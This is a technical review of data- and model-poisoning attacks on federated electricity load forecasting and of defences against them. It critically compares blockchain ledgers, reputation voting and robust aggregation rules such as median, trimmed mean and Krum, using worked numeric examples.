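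An agreed test set ensures that honest validators reach the same result, but somebody has to supply it. Rangwala and colleagues warn that attackers can corrupt the test data or design weights that score well on it. Proof of federated learning is particularly vulnerable because it rejects a backdoor only if the backdoor also makes ordinary predictions worse. The fairly crude attack in García-Márquez and colleagues' experiments usually did make them worse, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors that left ordinary accuracy unchanged.

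Clients make useful validators because they have relevant test data, but they may gain from rejecting a competitor's update. Li and colleagues remove the immediate conflict by keeping clients out of training while they serve on a committee. But clients still have a reason to mark others down if rewards or future committee seats depend on scores.

This is hard to prove in many systems because validators use private test data. Anyone can see how a validator voted, but nobody else can repeat the test. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) has validators compare updates with one another and publish the figures behind each vote. One figure is the size of the update in each layer of the network, relative to the median of the updates the validator holds. Anyone can recalculate it from public data. Another shows whether the update points in roughly the same direction as the others. A rejected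 client can challenge this figure, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used.

The system also prevents clients from adapting their updates to everyone else's. All clients publish hashes of their updates before anyone reveals theirs, so an attacker has to commit to an update without seeing the honest ones from that round. Identical hashes expose a client that has copied another's update.

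Abed and colleagues permanently remove only participants whose published records prove that they broke the rules, such as validators whose votes contradict their own figures. An update that merely looks unusual lowers the client's reputation and can lead to a five-round suspension, which doubles each time. They reason that removing an honest participant by mistake also removes its data. The same would apply to the night-shift worker whose consumption looks wrong to others. In tests on medical images with uneven data, the share of flagged updates that were truly malicious was 49% higher than with the best existing systems. Comparing updates still fails if colluding clients supply most of the updates that a validator holds, because they then determine the median.

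### Forecasting without a server or a ledger

Some researchers remove the server and let clients pass models directly to one another, with no ledger or vote. *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting* (Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues, 2024) compares this setup with an ordinary server, using three public records of hourly load in the United States, each divided among ten clients. Client 1 trained on flipped data, in which rising trends became falling ones and vice versa.

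The study's headline result is the MAPE under attack for three records, given as 6.07%, 18.49% and 10.19% with a server and 0.48%, 4.29% and 0.70% without one. All six figures are errors of Client 1, the one with the flipped data, so they don't measure harm to honest clients. The 0.70% is also listed for the third record (COMED) but belongs to the first (APE). The COMED errors without a server were between 3.98% and 4.88%.

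The table gives the full comparison. In the line and the ring, each client passes the model to a neighbour. In the bus arrangement, each client sends the model to all the clients after it.

| Load record | Clients | Server | Line | Ring | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Client 1 (attacked) | 6.07% | 3.48% | 0.48% | 0.70% |
| APE | Mean of the nine honest clients | 0.59% | 0.13% | 0.57% | 0.26% |
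| PJME | Client 1 (attacked) | 18.49% | 5.27% | 4.29% | 5.70% |
| PJME | Mean of the nine honest clients | 0.91% | 0.13% | 0.57% | 0.33% |
| COMED | Client 1 (attacked) | 10.19% | 4.88% | 4.55% | 3.98% |
| COMED | Mean of the nine honest clients | 1.81% | 0.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |

Honest clients did better without a server in every case, but by much less than a reader would expect from the headline. In the ring network on the first record, the difference was close to zero.

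It isn't clear how much of any difference the attack caused. Shabbir and colleagues report only one error without an attack, 2.71%, for the server's global model on a sample of all the clients' data. Under attack, that model's error rose to between 8.6% and 15.3%, so the flipped data harmed it. They give no attack-free figure for the arrangements without a server, which may have been more accurate to begin with. The honest clients' own errors are not comparable with the 2.71%, since their averages were lower even under attack. Without an attack, Manzoor and colleagues measured an error of 1.4% on what appears to be the same COMED record, with a server and the same size of network. The 1.81% in the table is not much higher.

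Some of the errors are also implausibly small. One honest client in the line had a MAPE of 0.0044%, which is less than 1 MW on a load of about 15,000 MW. Forecasts of regional load are normally far less accurate, so the small percentages may reflect a measurement problem.

How the model travels could explain much of the gap. Suppose the correct weight is 0.50, Client 1 passes on 1.00, and each honest client's training halves the error. In a ring, Client 2 gets 0.75, Client 3 gets 0.625 and Client 10 gets about 0.501. With a server, the average is 0.55 and every honest client trains it down to 0.525. The ring therefore harms the attacker's nearest neighbour more than the server does, and distant clients less. The results on the first record fit this pattern. Client 2's error was 3.67% in the ring and 1.49% with the server, although Client 1's own error was far lower in the ring.

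The attacker was always Client 1, so nine honest clients trained the model after it. If the attacker were last in line and the operator used the model it produced, no honest training would follow the attack. Honest training also repairs the model especially well here because all ten clients share one region's load, as in Manzoor and colleagues' tests.

Shabbir and colleagues tested only false readings. A client that makes up its own model weights would probably be more dangerous without a server. If a server averages ten clients' weights and the other nine average 0.50, the client has to send a conspicuous 5.50 to raise the result to 1.00. In a ring, it can send 1.00 directly to its neighbour, which has no other updates to compare it with.

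## What blockchain-based energy forecasting systems have been shown to stop

Researchers who publish designs for blockchain-based energy forecasting often promise protection against both falsified records and poisoned updates. Most of them measured forecast accuracy or ledger speed, and very few tested the forecast under attack.

Five of the systems forecast electricity. *Blockchain-Based Distributed Federated Learning in Smart Grid* (Antal and colleagues, 2022) describes one for prosumers, households that both use and generate electricity. The system in *PoQ-Consensus Based Private Electricity Consumption Forecasting via Federated Learning* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the consumption of a community in Tianjin, China. The one in *Rethinking BiLSTM Superiority under Severe Data Heterogeneity in Federated Load Forecasting* (Lubwama, Ahakonye and colleagues, 2025) records forecasts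 on a ledger. *Empowering Local Energy Communities with Blockchain-Based Federated Forecasting and Zero-Knowledge Proof Verification* (Turazza, Pietri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that predicts the surplus of neighbours who share batteries and solar generation. The newest system, in *Towards a cybersecure and privacy enhanced smart grid* (Tariq, Anjum and colleagues, March 2026), was tested on household data from Pakistan.

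Three systems from neighbouring fields are useful for comparison. Umar, Abadi and colleagues (2025) forecast the weather in *Decentralized Weather Forecasting via Distributed Machine Learning and Blockchain-Based Model Validation*. Khan (2025) predicts the load on cloud computers in a master's thesis, *Enhancing Data Integrity in Federated Learning for Cloud Load Prediction Using Blockchain*. Meng and Li (2022), in *SFedChain*, designed a system for networks of energy storage devices but tested it on news articles.

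Most of these systems use Ethereum, a blockchain that can store and run small programs called smart contracts. Users pay for each operation in units called gas. The price of gas in ether, Ethereum's currency, changes with demand.

| System | What goes on the ledger | Who accepts an update, and why | Attack tested | Ledger cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antal and colleagues | All model weights | Nobody; the contract averages whatever it receives | None | None |
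| Zhu and colleagues | Weights, accuracy and quality scores | Participants, based on past accuracy | Tampering with 10–50% of the consumption data; it succeeded 5–26% of the time, against 76–99% without the system | None |
| Lubwama and colleagues | Forecasts and actual loads | Nobody; approved validators maintain the record | None | 166 milliseconds per forecast, 147 forecasts a minute |
| Turazza and colleagues | A hash of each global model; users' efficiency scores | Nobody; the contract checks proofs about finished forecasts | None | 1.4 seconds to verify a proof; gas figures from other papers |
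| Tariq and colleagues | Hashes of client and house identifiers | Nobody; the contracts reject repeated hashes | None | 0.03 seconds and 0.000526 ether per entry, on a simulator |
| Umar and colleagues (weather) | A hash of each submitted model | Clients with enough reputation, by scoring the model | Attacks on the contract, none on the model | 1.7 million gas to install the contract |
| Khan (computing load) | A hash of each update, with the decision on it | Three filters | False training targets; RMSE 0.111 without an attack, 0.293 with it, 0.117 with the filters on | None |
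| Meng and Li (news articles) | Updates and global models | A contract and a committee, based on accuracy and past credit | Mislabelled data, at strengths of 10–50%; a few bad clients did little harm | None for the ledger alone |

Of the five electricity systems, only Zhu and colleagues' was tested against any attack. These five are not a complete list. Khan mentions another load-forecasting system, published in 2024, and describes it as concerned with privacy rather than with resisting attacks.

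### The one attack on an electricity forecast

Zhu and colleagues divided readings from 2017 and 2018 among five computers, as if each belonged to a different organisation, and tested the forecasts on January 2019. Each computer puts its weights on a private Ethereum ledger, along with its accuracy and the size of its training set. A consensus method called proof of quality then gives client $j$ a score from the point of view of participant $i$:

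$$Q_{ij} = (1-\lambda)\,Q_{ij}^{\text{direct}} + \lambda\,Q_{ij}^{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct score is participant $i$'s own average of the client's test accuracy over past rounds, weighted toward recent rounds. If each round counts half as much as the one after it, a client that scores 0.9, 0.9 and then 0.3 drops from 0.9 to about 0.56. The indirect score averages other participants' opinions of the client, giving more weight to participants whose past judgements resembled those of $i$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two scores, which give proof of quality a form of screening.

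The attack tampered with between 10% and 50% of the consumption data.

| Data tampered with | Attack success without blockchain | Attack success with blockchain | Accuracy without blockchain | Accuracy with blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 5% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 84% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 91% | 13% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 96% | 19% | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 99% | 26% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

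Accuracy here is 1 minus the size of the forecast error relative to actual consumption, so 0.95 means an error of about 5%. The system kept the forecast usable when the attacker controlled up to about a third of the data. When half the data was altered, the error was about half as large as consumption, which is too much for most purposes.

These are large differences, but it is hard to tell what caused them. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they altered the data, which of the five computers held the false values, or what counted as a successful attack. The timing of the alteration matters most, because hashes can expose only changes made after a client has recorded its update. Only the quality score could catch an earlier change. Zhu and colleagues say their system both traces updates and identifies malicious participants, but they switched the two functions on and off together, so the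 results don't show how much each contributed.

### Tariq and colleagues: hashed identifiers and untested claims

Tariq and colleagues used PRECON, a public record of a year's electricity use in 42 Pakistani households. A program assigns each household two random identifiers, a "client ID" and a "house number". It adds a secret random number, the salt, to each identifier and hashes the result. Two smart contracts store the hashes, one for each type of identifier.

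The contracts hold no hash of a reading or a model update. The hashed identifiers don't depend on the training data, so they can't prove that nobody altered it, although Tariq and colleagues write that they can. If somebody lowers a household's reading from 2.0 to 1.6 kWh, the household's identifier stays the same and its hash still matches. The hash also still matches if a client writes 5.50 as its model weight.

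Tariq and colleagues didn't test their system against poisoning. They give three arguments that it resists poisoning, but none is convincing as it stands.

The first claim is that Sybil attacks are less likely because only registered clients can take part. However, the published contracts accept any non-empty text that isn't already on the list, so anyone who can reach them could register 90 invented clients by submitting 90 random strings. The duplicate check doesn't help much, since a household can pick a new salt, get a new hash and register again.

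They also rely on weighting each update by the size of the client's data set. This does not filter out deviant updates, although they say it may, and it gives extra influence to a client that overstates how much data it has.

Their best argument is that the server clips each client's contribution, capping its size before averaging. This would reduce the effect of a crafted value of 5.50. But the published results probably don't come from models with clipping and noise applied as described. The server is also meant to add random noise to the average for privacy. The stated settings call for noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.9 on every weight, while the cap limits a client's whole contribution to a length of 1. That much noise should ruin a linear model, yet linear regression still explained 79% of the variation in consumption. The most accurate model was a random forest, a collection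 of decision trees, and the paper doesn't explain how the server clipped or averaged trees.

#### Do raw identifiers stay off the chain?

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of its contracts. According to the methodology, one contract links each original client ID to a hashed house number, and the other links each original house number to a hashed client ID. An equation repeats this:

$$\text{CID}_i \mapsto H(\text{HN}_i), \qquad \text{HN}_i \mapsto H(\text{CID}_i)$$

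Here CID is the client ID, HN is the house number and $H$ is the hash function. In this version, both raw identifiers would be on the ledger. The equation also uses unsalted hashes, so anyone could hash every house number in the second contract, look for the results in the first, and match each house to its client ID within seconds.

The pseudocode later in the paper stores only salted hashes and a note that each hash exists. This matches the paper's claim that no raw identifier reaches the ledger and its reported count of zero leaks. The pseudocode probably describes the program that ran, since it is more detailed and fits the results. Anyone who builds the system from the equation would expose the raw identifiers that the design is supposed to hide.

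Leaking the "house number" would have done little harm in the experiment, because it is a random 128-bit code that reveals nothing without the separate list connecting codes to households. The readings are more sensitive, but the design protects them less carefully. Homes send their data to a server that combines it into one file, so whoever controls the server can read or change all of it before training starts. The experiment split such a file among five simulated clients.

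The program also deletes both identifiers before training. Tariq and colleagues say records of each round's updates would let investigators trace a problem to a particular client, but neither contract has a function for recording updates.

#### What the entries cost

In tests on Ganache, a program that simulates Ethereum on a single computer, each entry used about 39,150 gas and took 0.03 seconds. A client would wait much longer on the public network, where a new block appears about every 12 seconds, but this delay hardly matters for a one-off registration. Two entries per household cost about 0.001 ether.

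Storing a hash of every update, one per household per round, would cost about 2.2 ether for 42 households over 100 rounds at the same fee. A private ledger run by the utility and its partners would avoid the fee.

The accuracy results also deserve some caution, because the model predicts a household's total consumption from inputs that include the consumption of individual rooms and appliances. Tariq and colleagues say they forecast the next hour, but they describe no step that pairs one hour's inputs with the next hour's total. If the inputs and the total came from the same moment, the model was partly just adding up the room and appliance readings.

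### Weights, hashes or forecasts on the ledger

Antal and colleagues went furthest in replacing the server. Each household posts its full set of weights to a smart contract, which averages them. Everyone can repeat the calculation, so nobody can secretly report a false average. This is an advantage over an ordinary server, though the study didn't test it with an attack.

The contract cannot reject bad updates, so it would average in a deliberately crafted one with the rest. Antal and colleagues acknowledge that malicious participants could post wrong weights. They suggest vetting new members, perhaps through the local grid operator. This would help against strangers, but not against an intruder who takes over an approved household's device.

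They tested the system on a private Ethereum network and warn that gas costs could be very high on a public one. A rough estimate supports this. Their neural network has 26 inputs and 30 hidden units, so with one output for each hour of the next day, it has 1,554 weights. Ethereum charges about 5,000 gas to change one stored number, so if each weight has its own storage slot, a single household's update costs nearly 8 million gas. At the gas price implied by Tariq and colleagues' fee, that is about 0.1 ether per household per round. Storing only a hash would cost a tiny fraction of this, but the contract could not then compute the average.

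The blockchain system had an average MAPE of 14.4% when each household kept its own data, compared with 10.8% for households that trained alone and 9.5% for a model trained centrally on all the data. Households did better on average without the shared model, although one with unusually uniform data gained from it. The ledger probably didn't cause the lower accuracy, since it performs ordinary averaging. Mixing the households' data before training gave better results, which suggests that differences between households were the cause.

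Turazza and colleagues keep a central server and record a hash of every global model it produces. The hashes let users check that they all have the same model, but not whether that model has been poisoned.

Their system also rewards users who consume less than forecast. Once a week, a user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a calculation without seeing the private values behind it. The proof covers the use of the finished model but not its training, so it cannot reveal a poisoned update. Turazza and colleagues acknowledge that users could cheat with false readings unless certified meters authenticate the data.

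Even with certified meters, the proof may establish less than intended. In the theoretical description, anyone can see which model and which meter record a proof refers to. But the version that Turazza and colleagues built and measured has no public inputs, and its only public output is the user's score. Such a proof shows that some model and some reading give that score, but it doesn't tie the score to the model on the ledger or to a particular meter, so a user could choose values that earn a reward.

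A proof took about 5 seconds to create and 1.4 seconds to verify on a laptop. Turazza and colleagues estimate that a round in which 1,000 of 5,000 users take part would last 80 seconds with 64 computers creating proofs in parallel. But their formula counts the verification time only once, and verifying 1,000 proofs one after another at the measured speed would take over 23 minutes. Turazza and colleagues did not measure gas, but cite under 230,000 per verification. Each verification therefore uses up to six times as much gas as one of Tariq and colleagues' entries, and is repeated every week for every user.

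Lubwama and colleagues record forecasts and actual loads, but not model updates. These records could help an operator notice that forecast errors have grown and work out when the problem began, but they can't keep a bad update out of the model. The system's reported security score of 97% comes from a vulnerability scan of the smart contract's code, not a test of resistance to attack.

At 147 forecasts a minute, the ledger could handle hourly forecasts for about 8,800 households. But recording each household's actual load would defeat the purpose of federated learning, because everyone with access to the ledger could see the readings. The problem didn't arise in the experiment, which appears to have used the load of a large American utility.

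### A scoring vote for weather models

Umar and colleagues write that blockchain doesn't prevent model poisoning, since a malicious client can still submit a manipulated update, and that permanent storage can make matters worse by preserving the poisoned model. They therefore add a vote on quality.

A client uploads its model to IPFS, a file-sharing network that identifies each file by its hash, and records the hash in a smart contract. Other clients score the model, provided they have at least 10 reputation points. If $r_i$ is the reputation of client $i$ and $s_i$ its score for the model, the result is

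$$S = \frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

A model that beats the current one in the vote replaces it completely. The system doesn't average models, so a crafted update that loses the vote can't move the shared model even partly towards an attacker's target. However, an attacker who wins one vote by deception replaces the whole model.

New clients start with no reputation. The system's owner appoints administrators, who start with the highest reputation and register everyone else, so at first the result depends almost entirely on people the owner has chosen. Umar and colleagues list this reliance on a central owner as a limitation.

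The contract's functions passed all 20 tests after some corrections, including a fix for an error that had made the contract miscalculate scores. In simulated attacks, a group of low-reputation accounts failed to influence the vote, and an attempt to exploit the contract by calling it again before it had finished also failed. These are useful checks on the voting software, but nobody submitted a poisoned weather model, so it is unknown whether honest clients would have given it a low score. According to a caption in the paper, the component for testing models doesn't exist yet, so voters have to judge a model by some other means.

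Deploying the contract initially took 2.24 million gas. After the team simplified the code, it took 1.71 million, or about 0.006 ether at the gas price they used. They give no figure for submitting or scoring a model, which clients would do far more often.

### Was it the ledger or the filter?

Three of the eight teams corrupted training data and measured the effect on the model: Zhu and colleagues, Khan, and Meng and Li. All three combined a ledger with some way of judging updates, and none tested either alone.

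The system in Khan's thesis runs each update through three filters, which check its size, its effect on validation error and the client's past behaviour. It then records the decision in a ledger with a hash of the update. The attack raised the RMSE by 164%, and the complete system cut the increase to 5.5%. The ledger can't have contributed to this recovery because it only records what the filters have decided. The ledger is a plain spreadsheet file, and the thesis describes no links between entries and no copies held by other parties, so anyone able to edit the file could change past records. Khan doesn't state what share of the clients were attackers, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

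Meng and Li simulated 50 storage devices and gave some of them news articles with the wrong topic labels. Accuracy did not noticeably fall when only a few devices had wrong labels. In their system, a smart contract checks each update before the ledger accepts it, and a committee of clients with good track records approves the average of the updates. The result is weak evidence about forecasting, where a false reading can be slightly wrong and still plausible. Meng and Li also did not compare their system with the same checks on an ordinary server.

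The best evidence on this question still comes from García-Márquez and colleagues' tests on images. In those tests, a screening rule stopped a backdoor about equally well with and without a ledger, while a proof-of-work ledger with plain averaging gave no protection. The improvement Zhu and colleagues measured therefore probably came mostly from their quality scores, if the false data were already present during training. To find out, they would need to run the same attack on four versions of the system: with neither defence, only the ledger, only the scores, and both.

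Such an experiment would still not test the attacks a ledger is meant to stop, like a false average from a compromised server or a rewritten entry. None of the eight teams reports testing any of these attacks on its forecasting system.

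## Screening updates for poison

A signature check passes both a false value of 5.50 and a true value of 0.50, and a ledger will store either one. Keeping the false value out of the forecast requires examining the number itself.

A screening rule can compare the clients' updates with one another or evaluate them on test data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on water systems, points out that the standard rules use only the parameters a client submits, not the data behind them. The server has to infer false readings from their effect on the weights. The server also has to see each client's update, which some encryption methods prevent.

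### Comparing updates with one another

The simplest rule limits how far one client can push. The server measures the length, or norm, of each client's change by squaring the change in every weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the change $\Delta_i$ is longer than a limit $C$, the server shortens it:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

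Suppose the round in the ten-client example began with a global weight of 0.45 and the server limits each client's change to 0.10. The honest changes lie between 0.03 and 0.07, so the server doesn't alter them. The tenth client sends 5.50, a change of 5.05, which the server cuts to 0.10. Its weight then counts as 0.55, and the mean is 0.505 instead of 1.00.

The limit is hard to choose. A limit of 5 would leave the mean at 0.995, and a limit of 0.01 would slow honest training by allowing only tiny steps. Zhang and Sikdar (2025) avoid setting a limit in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*. Their server discards the updates with the largest and smallest norms and averages the rest.

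The *median* and the *trimmed mean* treat each weight separately. With the tenth client at 5.50, the sorted values are 0.48, 0.49, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52 and 5.50. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth values, which is 0.50. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping 0.48 and 5.50 gives a trimmed mean of 0.5025.

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates and keeps only one of them. Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), who use it as a benchmark in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, give a formula equivalent to

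$$\text{Krum} = w_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|w_i - w_j\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of $n-f-2$ updates closest to client $i$'s, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers the server expects. With ten clients and one expected attacker, each client's score is the sum of its squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. A client at 0.50 scores 0.0008 and the attacker scores about 175, so Krum selects 0.50.

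The table adds two cases, one where the tenth client sends a false value within the honest range and one where the ninth client joins the attack.

| Rule | Tenth client sends 5.50 | Tenth client sends 0.52 | Ninth and tenth both send 5.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.00 | 0.502 | 1.50 |
| Norm limit of 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.502 | 0.509 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.5025 | 0.5025 | 1.13 |
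| Krum, one attacker expected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trimmed mean fails against two attackers because it drops only one high value. The median remains reliable as long as attackers are in the minority and the honest values lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires more than $2f+2$ clients when $f$ of them are attackers, so with ten clients it covers up to three attackers.

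The norm limit doesn't affect the false 0.52. The trimmed mean ends up slightly further from 0.50 than the plain mean because it drops the honest 0.48 and keeps one of the two 0.52s. The median and Krum stay at 0.50 only because so many honest values are already 0.50. The error from one round is tiny, but small errors can add up over many rounds if honest training corrects them slowly.

Krum also takes a lot of computation, because the server must measure the distance between every pair of updates, which is 45 distances for ten clients and about 500,000 for a thousand. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), rules that work weight by weight need less computation and can tolerate up to 50% attackers under certain assumptions.

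With many weights, the rules can miss different attacks. Suppose a model has 1,600 weights and each honest client is typically 0.01 from the honest mean on every weight. Each client's distance from the mean over the whole model is then $0.01 \times \sqrt{1600} = 0.4$. An update that matches the honest mean except on one weight, where it is 0.4 too high, is about as close to the others as they are to one another, so Krum could select it. The median would ignore that one extreme value, but it can miss an update whose values all stay within the honest range and are harmful only in combination. Zhang and Sikdar see the same weakness in the trimmed mean. The Bulyan rule therefore uses Krum to choose a set of updates and then trims the values within it.

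### Testing updates on data

A server can also weight each client by how well its model forecasts readings that nobody used for training. If the tenth client's 5.50 produces such bad forecasts that the server cuts its factor to a hundredth of the others', the global weight is

$$\frac{4.50 + 0.01 \times 5.50}{9.01} \approx 0.506$$

This method depends on who measures each client's error. Sievers and colleagues describe a trusted validation set, but their experiment weights each client by its local validation loss, which is its error on its own validation readings. A real attacker could report a low loss to gain influence. The simulated attackers reported their losses truthfully, so the results below show how the method performs when no client lies about its loss.

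Peivand and Nosratabadi's system for controlling connected microgrids has the same problem. Their server applies a trimmed mean and gives more weight to microgrids that perform well and raise few false alarms, but each microgrid reports its own performance. Their convergence guarantee also requires that fewer than a quarter of the participants are attackers, so it doesn't hold if even one of the four microgrids in their simulation is an attacker.

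### Three designs tested on load forecasts

Manzoor's thesis groups similar updates in a method called layer-based anomaly-aware federated averaging. For each layer of the neural network, the server:

1. sorts the clients into two groups with similar weights
2. measures the largest distance between two clients within each group
3. measures the distance between the centres of the groups
4. discards the smaller group if the centres are further apart than any two clients in the same group, and otherwise averages everybody.

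In the ten-client example, the attacker's value of 5.50 forms its own group. The group centres are 5.00 apart, while the honest values differ by at most 0.04, so the server drops the attacker and gets 0.50. Because the server screens each layer separately, a client with one bad layer can still contribute the others.

The rule is less reliable when the false value is 0.52. The best split then falls between 0.50 and 0.51, grouping the attacker with three honest clients. The centres are 0.022 apart, slightly more than the 0.02 spread of the larger group, so the server discards all four and gets 0.493.

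In Manzoor's tests, attackers corrupted one layer at a time. The average MAPE stayed at about 2.8% when 10% to 40% of the clients were attackers, whereas under plain averaging it rose as the number of attackers grew. At 50% the method did much worse, because honest clients no longer formed a majority it could identify, though it still beat plain averaging. The grouping made training take about 19% longer.

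The thesis also tests a method that limits what any update can change, without looking for attackers. The server averages only one randomly chosen layer per round. Under a flipping attack, the mean absolute error was 0.081 kWh, compared with 0.19 kWh for plain averaging. Completely random weights raised the error to 0.109 kWh.

In *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues have each client send only whether each weight should go up or down, and the majority decides. A change of 5.05 therefore counts the same as a change of 0.05. An attacker can still decide the result when the honest clients are almost evenly split, but the weight then moves by only one small step.

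The test used Australian household readings divided among ten clients. Both methods had a MAPE of 9.7% without an attack. The table shows their MAPE under attack.

| Compromised clients | False readings, plain averaging | False readings, majority vote | Crafted updates, plain averaging | Crafted updates, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 10.1% | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 25.7% | 12.2% | 27.1% | 10.8% |
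| 30% | 38.9% | 17.3% | 42.2% | 14.1% |

The vote clearly helps, but Husnoo and colleagues are too generous in calling the remaining increases in error insignificant. When 30% of clients are attackers, the error is still 45% to 78% higher than without an attack. Their guarantee against crafted updates doesn't apply in that case either, because it covers only attackers who make up less than a quarter of the clients.

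They also simulated colluding clients that used both attacks. With 40% of the clients colluding, the MAPE was 16.4% with the vote and 39.5% without it. At 20% and 30%, though, the colluders did less damage to plain averaging than attackers who used either method alone, so the simulated collusion was probably not very effective.

The bigger reservation is that Husnoo and colleagues shuffled the readings of 210 customers and gave each of the ten clients an equal share, so all the clients had much the same mix of households. Honest clients then mostly agree on the direction of an update, which suits a majority vote. They would disagree far more often if each client were one home.

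### How much accuracy the defences recovered

Sievers and colleagues tested three defences, separately and together, against the strongest version of each of their attacks, which used either random noise or learned perturbations of the readings. The defences were groups of five homes instead of two, weighting by validation loss, and local retraining. In local retraining, each honest home trains the finished model further on its own readings. The table shows the honest homes' RMSE relative to federated training without an attack. A negative figure means better forecasts than that baseline.

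| Defence | Load, noise | Load, learned | Solar, noise | Solar, learned | Net load, noise | Net load, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | +46% | +41% | +131% | +27% | +27% |
| Groups of five | +3% | +1% | +19% | +35% | +6% | +9% |
| Loss weighting | +17% | +4% | +17% | +2% | +23% | +4% |
| Local retraining | −11% | −11% | −1% | −2% | −13% | −13% |
| All three | −17% | −17% | +2% | +1% | −18% | −18% |

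Loss weighting almost eliminated the damage from the learned attack but did little against noise on load and net load. Sievers and colleagues suggest that random perturbations are hard to identify. The attackers' own errors support this, since their load error rose by 24% under noise, half as much as under the learned attack. The server, which weights updates by validation loss, therefore probably reduced the attackers' weight less under noise.

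The figures for groups of five look better than they should because the experiment kept one attacker per group. Enlarging the groups therefore also reduced the number of attackers among the 20 homes from ten to four. A utility can't remove attackers by redrawing its groups. If all ten had stayed, they would still have made up half of each group on average.

These groups were also random. Sievers and colleagues describe grouping homes with similar consumption, which could isolate an attacker whose readings differ from everyone else's, but they didn't test it here. Strict grouping has drawbacks, since small groups learn less from one another and give any attacker who gets in a larger share of the average.

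Loss weighting did worse against the backdoor, which disturbed only the hours from 10:30 to 12:30. For net load under noise, the error in that window was 28% above the clean level with loss weighting and 22% above it with no defence. A two-hour fault has little effect on the loss for a whole day, so it barely changes the weights. Loss weighting helped more against the learned solar backdoor, cutting the increase in error from 45% to 10%. Groups of five reduced the increase to 14%, and local retraining removed it.

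### Is local retraining a defence?

Retraining lets each household correct the shared model afterwards, but it doesn't distinguish honest updates from false ones. Many federated forecasting systems already retrain this way to personalise the model. The retrained forecasts beat the clean baseline, which suggests that much of the gain comes from personalisation, because removing the attack alone could only have brought the error back to that baseline.

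The errors after retraining support the same conclusion. Retraining on the household's own readings lowered the load RMSE from 0.139 to 0.102 under noise and from 0.169 to 0.103 under the learned attack, removing nearly all the difference between the two starting points. That isn't surprising, since the retraining could run for up to 50 passes through the data, the same limit as the original local training.

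Sievers and colleagues report no purely local model, and no retraining after a clean federated run, so their results can't settle whether a household would do just as well by training alone and ignoring the shared model. The shared model may still contribute something, because the combined defence had a load RMSE of 0.096, below the 0.102 for retraining alone. But the average for the combined defence covers 16 honest homes instead of ten, because there were fewer attackers. Errors varied by about 0.03 from home to home, so the difference may reflect which homes each average includes.

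Other studies had mixed results. The shared model slightly improved household forecasts in Briggs and colleagues' study, but made forecasts worse on average in Antal and colleagues' study. An operator should compare the shared model with local models on its own data before adding defences. If local models are as accurate, the safest choice is not to federate.

Retraining also leaves some users unprotected. A newly connected home benefits most from a shared model but has the fewest readings for correcting it. A grid operator that applies the global model directly to a district doesn't benefit from corrections made in individual homes. If someone has tampered with a household's meter, retraining fits the model to the false readings.

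### Honest households that look like attackers

Comparing updates works only if honest clients resemble one another. Suppose eight of the ten homes have no solar panels and report a weight of 0.50 for net load in the morning. The other two have panels, so their demand from the grid falls faster as the sun rises, and they honestly report 0.20. The plain mean is 0.44 and the trimmed mean is 0.46, but the median and Krum both give 0.50, which ignores the solar homes. With that weight, the model forecasts 1.0 kWh for a solar home whose net load actually falls from 2.0 to 0.4 kWh.

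A majority vote on directions has the same effect, because the two solar homes are outvoted whenever they disagree with the other eight. A battery can look even more suspicious. If it charges from rooftop panels between 10:30 and 12:30 every day, it changes the home's net load in the same hours that Sievers and colleagues chose for their backdoor. A holiday home has weeks of near-zero readings, which could also come from a broken meter.

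Another scheme in Manzoor's thesis comes closest to testing this. The server keeps a score for each client, raising it when the client's update falls in the larger of two groups and lowering it when the update falls in the smaller. It then uses the scores as weights when it averages the updates. The scheme targets an attack that prolongs training, and it cut the number of rounds under that attack from 263 to 120, compared with 72 without an attack.

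Manzoor then gave one client a very different consumption pattern. The global model was unstable for about 15 rounds, after which the client's weight fell towards zero and the model settled. The thesis presents this as a sign of robustness, which it was for the other nine clients, but the tenth lost its influence on the shared model despite having done nothing wrong.

The server can also make the updates more alike before screening them. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust federated learning, includes a step that replaces each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours. With ten clients and one expected attacker, the server averages each update with the eight closest to it. The solar homes' 0.20 becomes 0.43 and the other homes' 0.50 becomes 0.47, so the median is 0.47. The solar homes' updates affect the median again, although the model still doesn't suit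 those homes.

A utility usually knows which connections have solar panels, so it can instead compare solar homes only with each other and give them their own model. This solves the problem in the example, but strict grouping leaves fewer homes to compare. If the group has only two homes, an attacker in one of them controls half of the average, and neither the median nor Krum can identify the false value.

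### Attacks built to resemble honest updates

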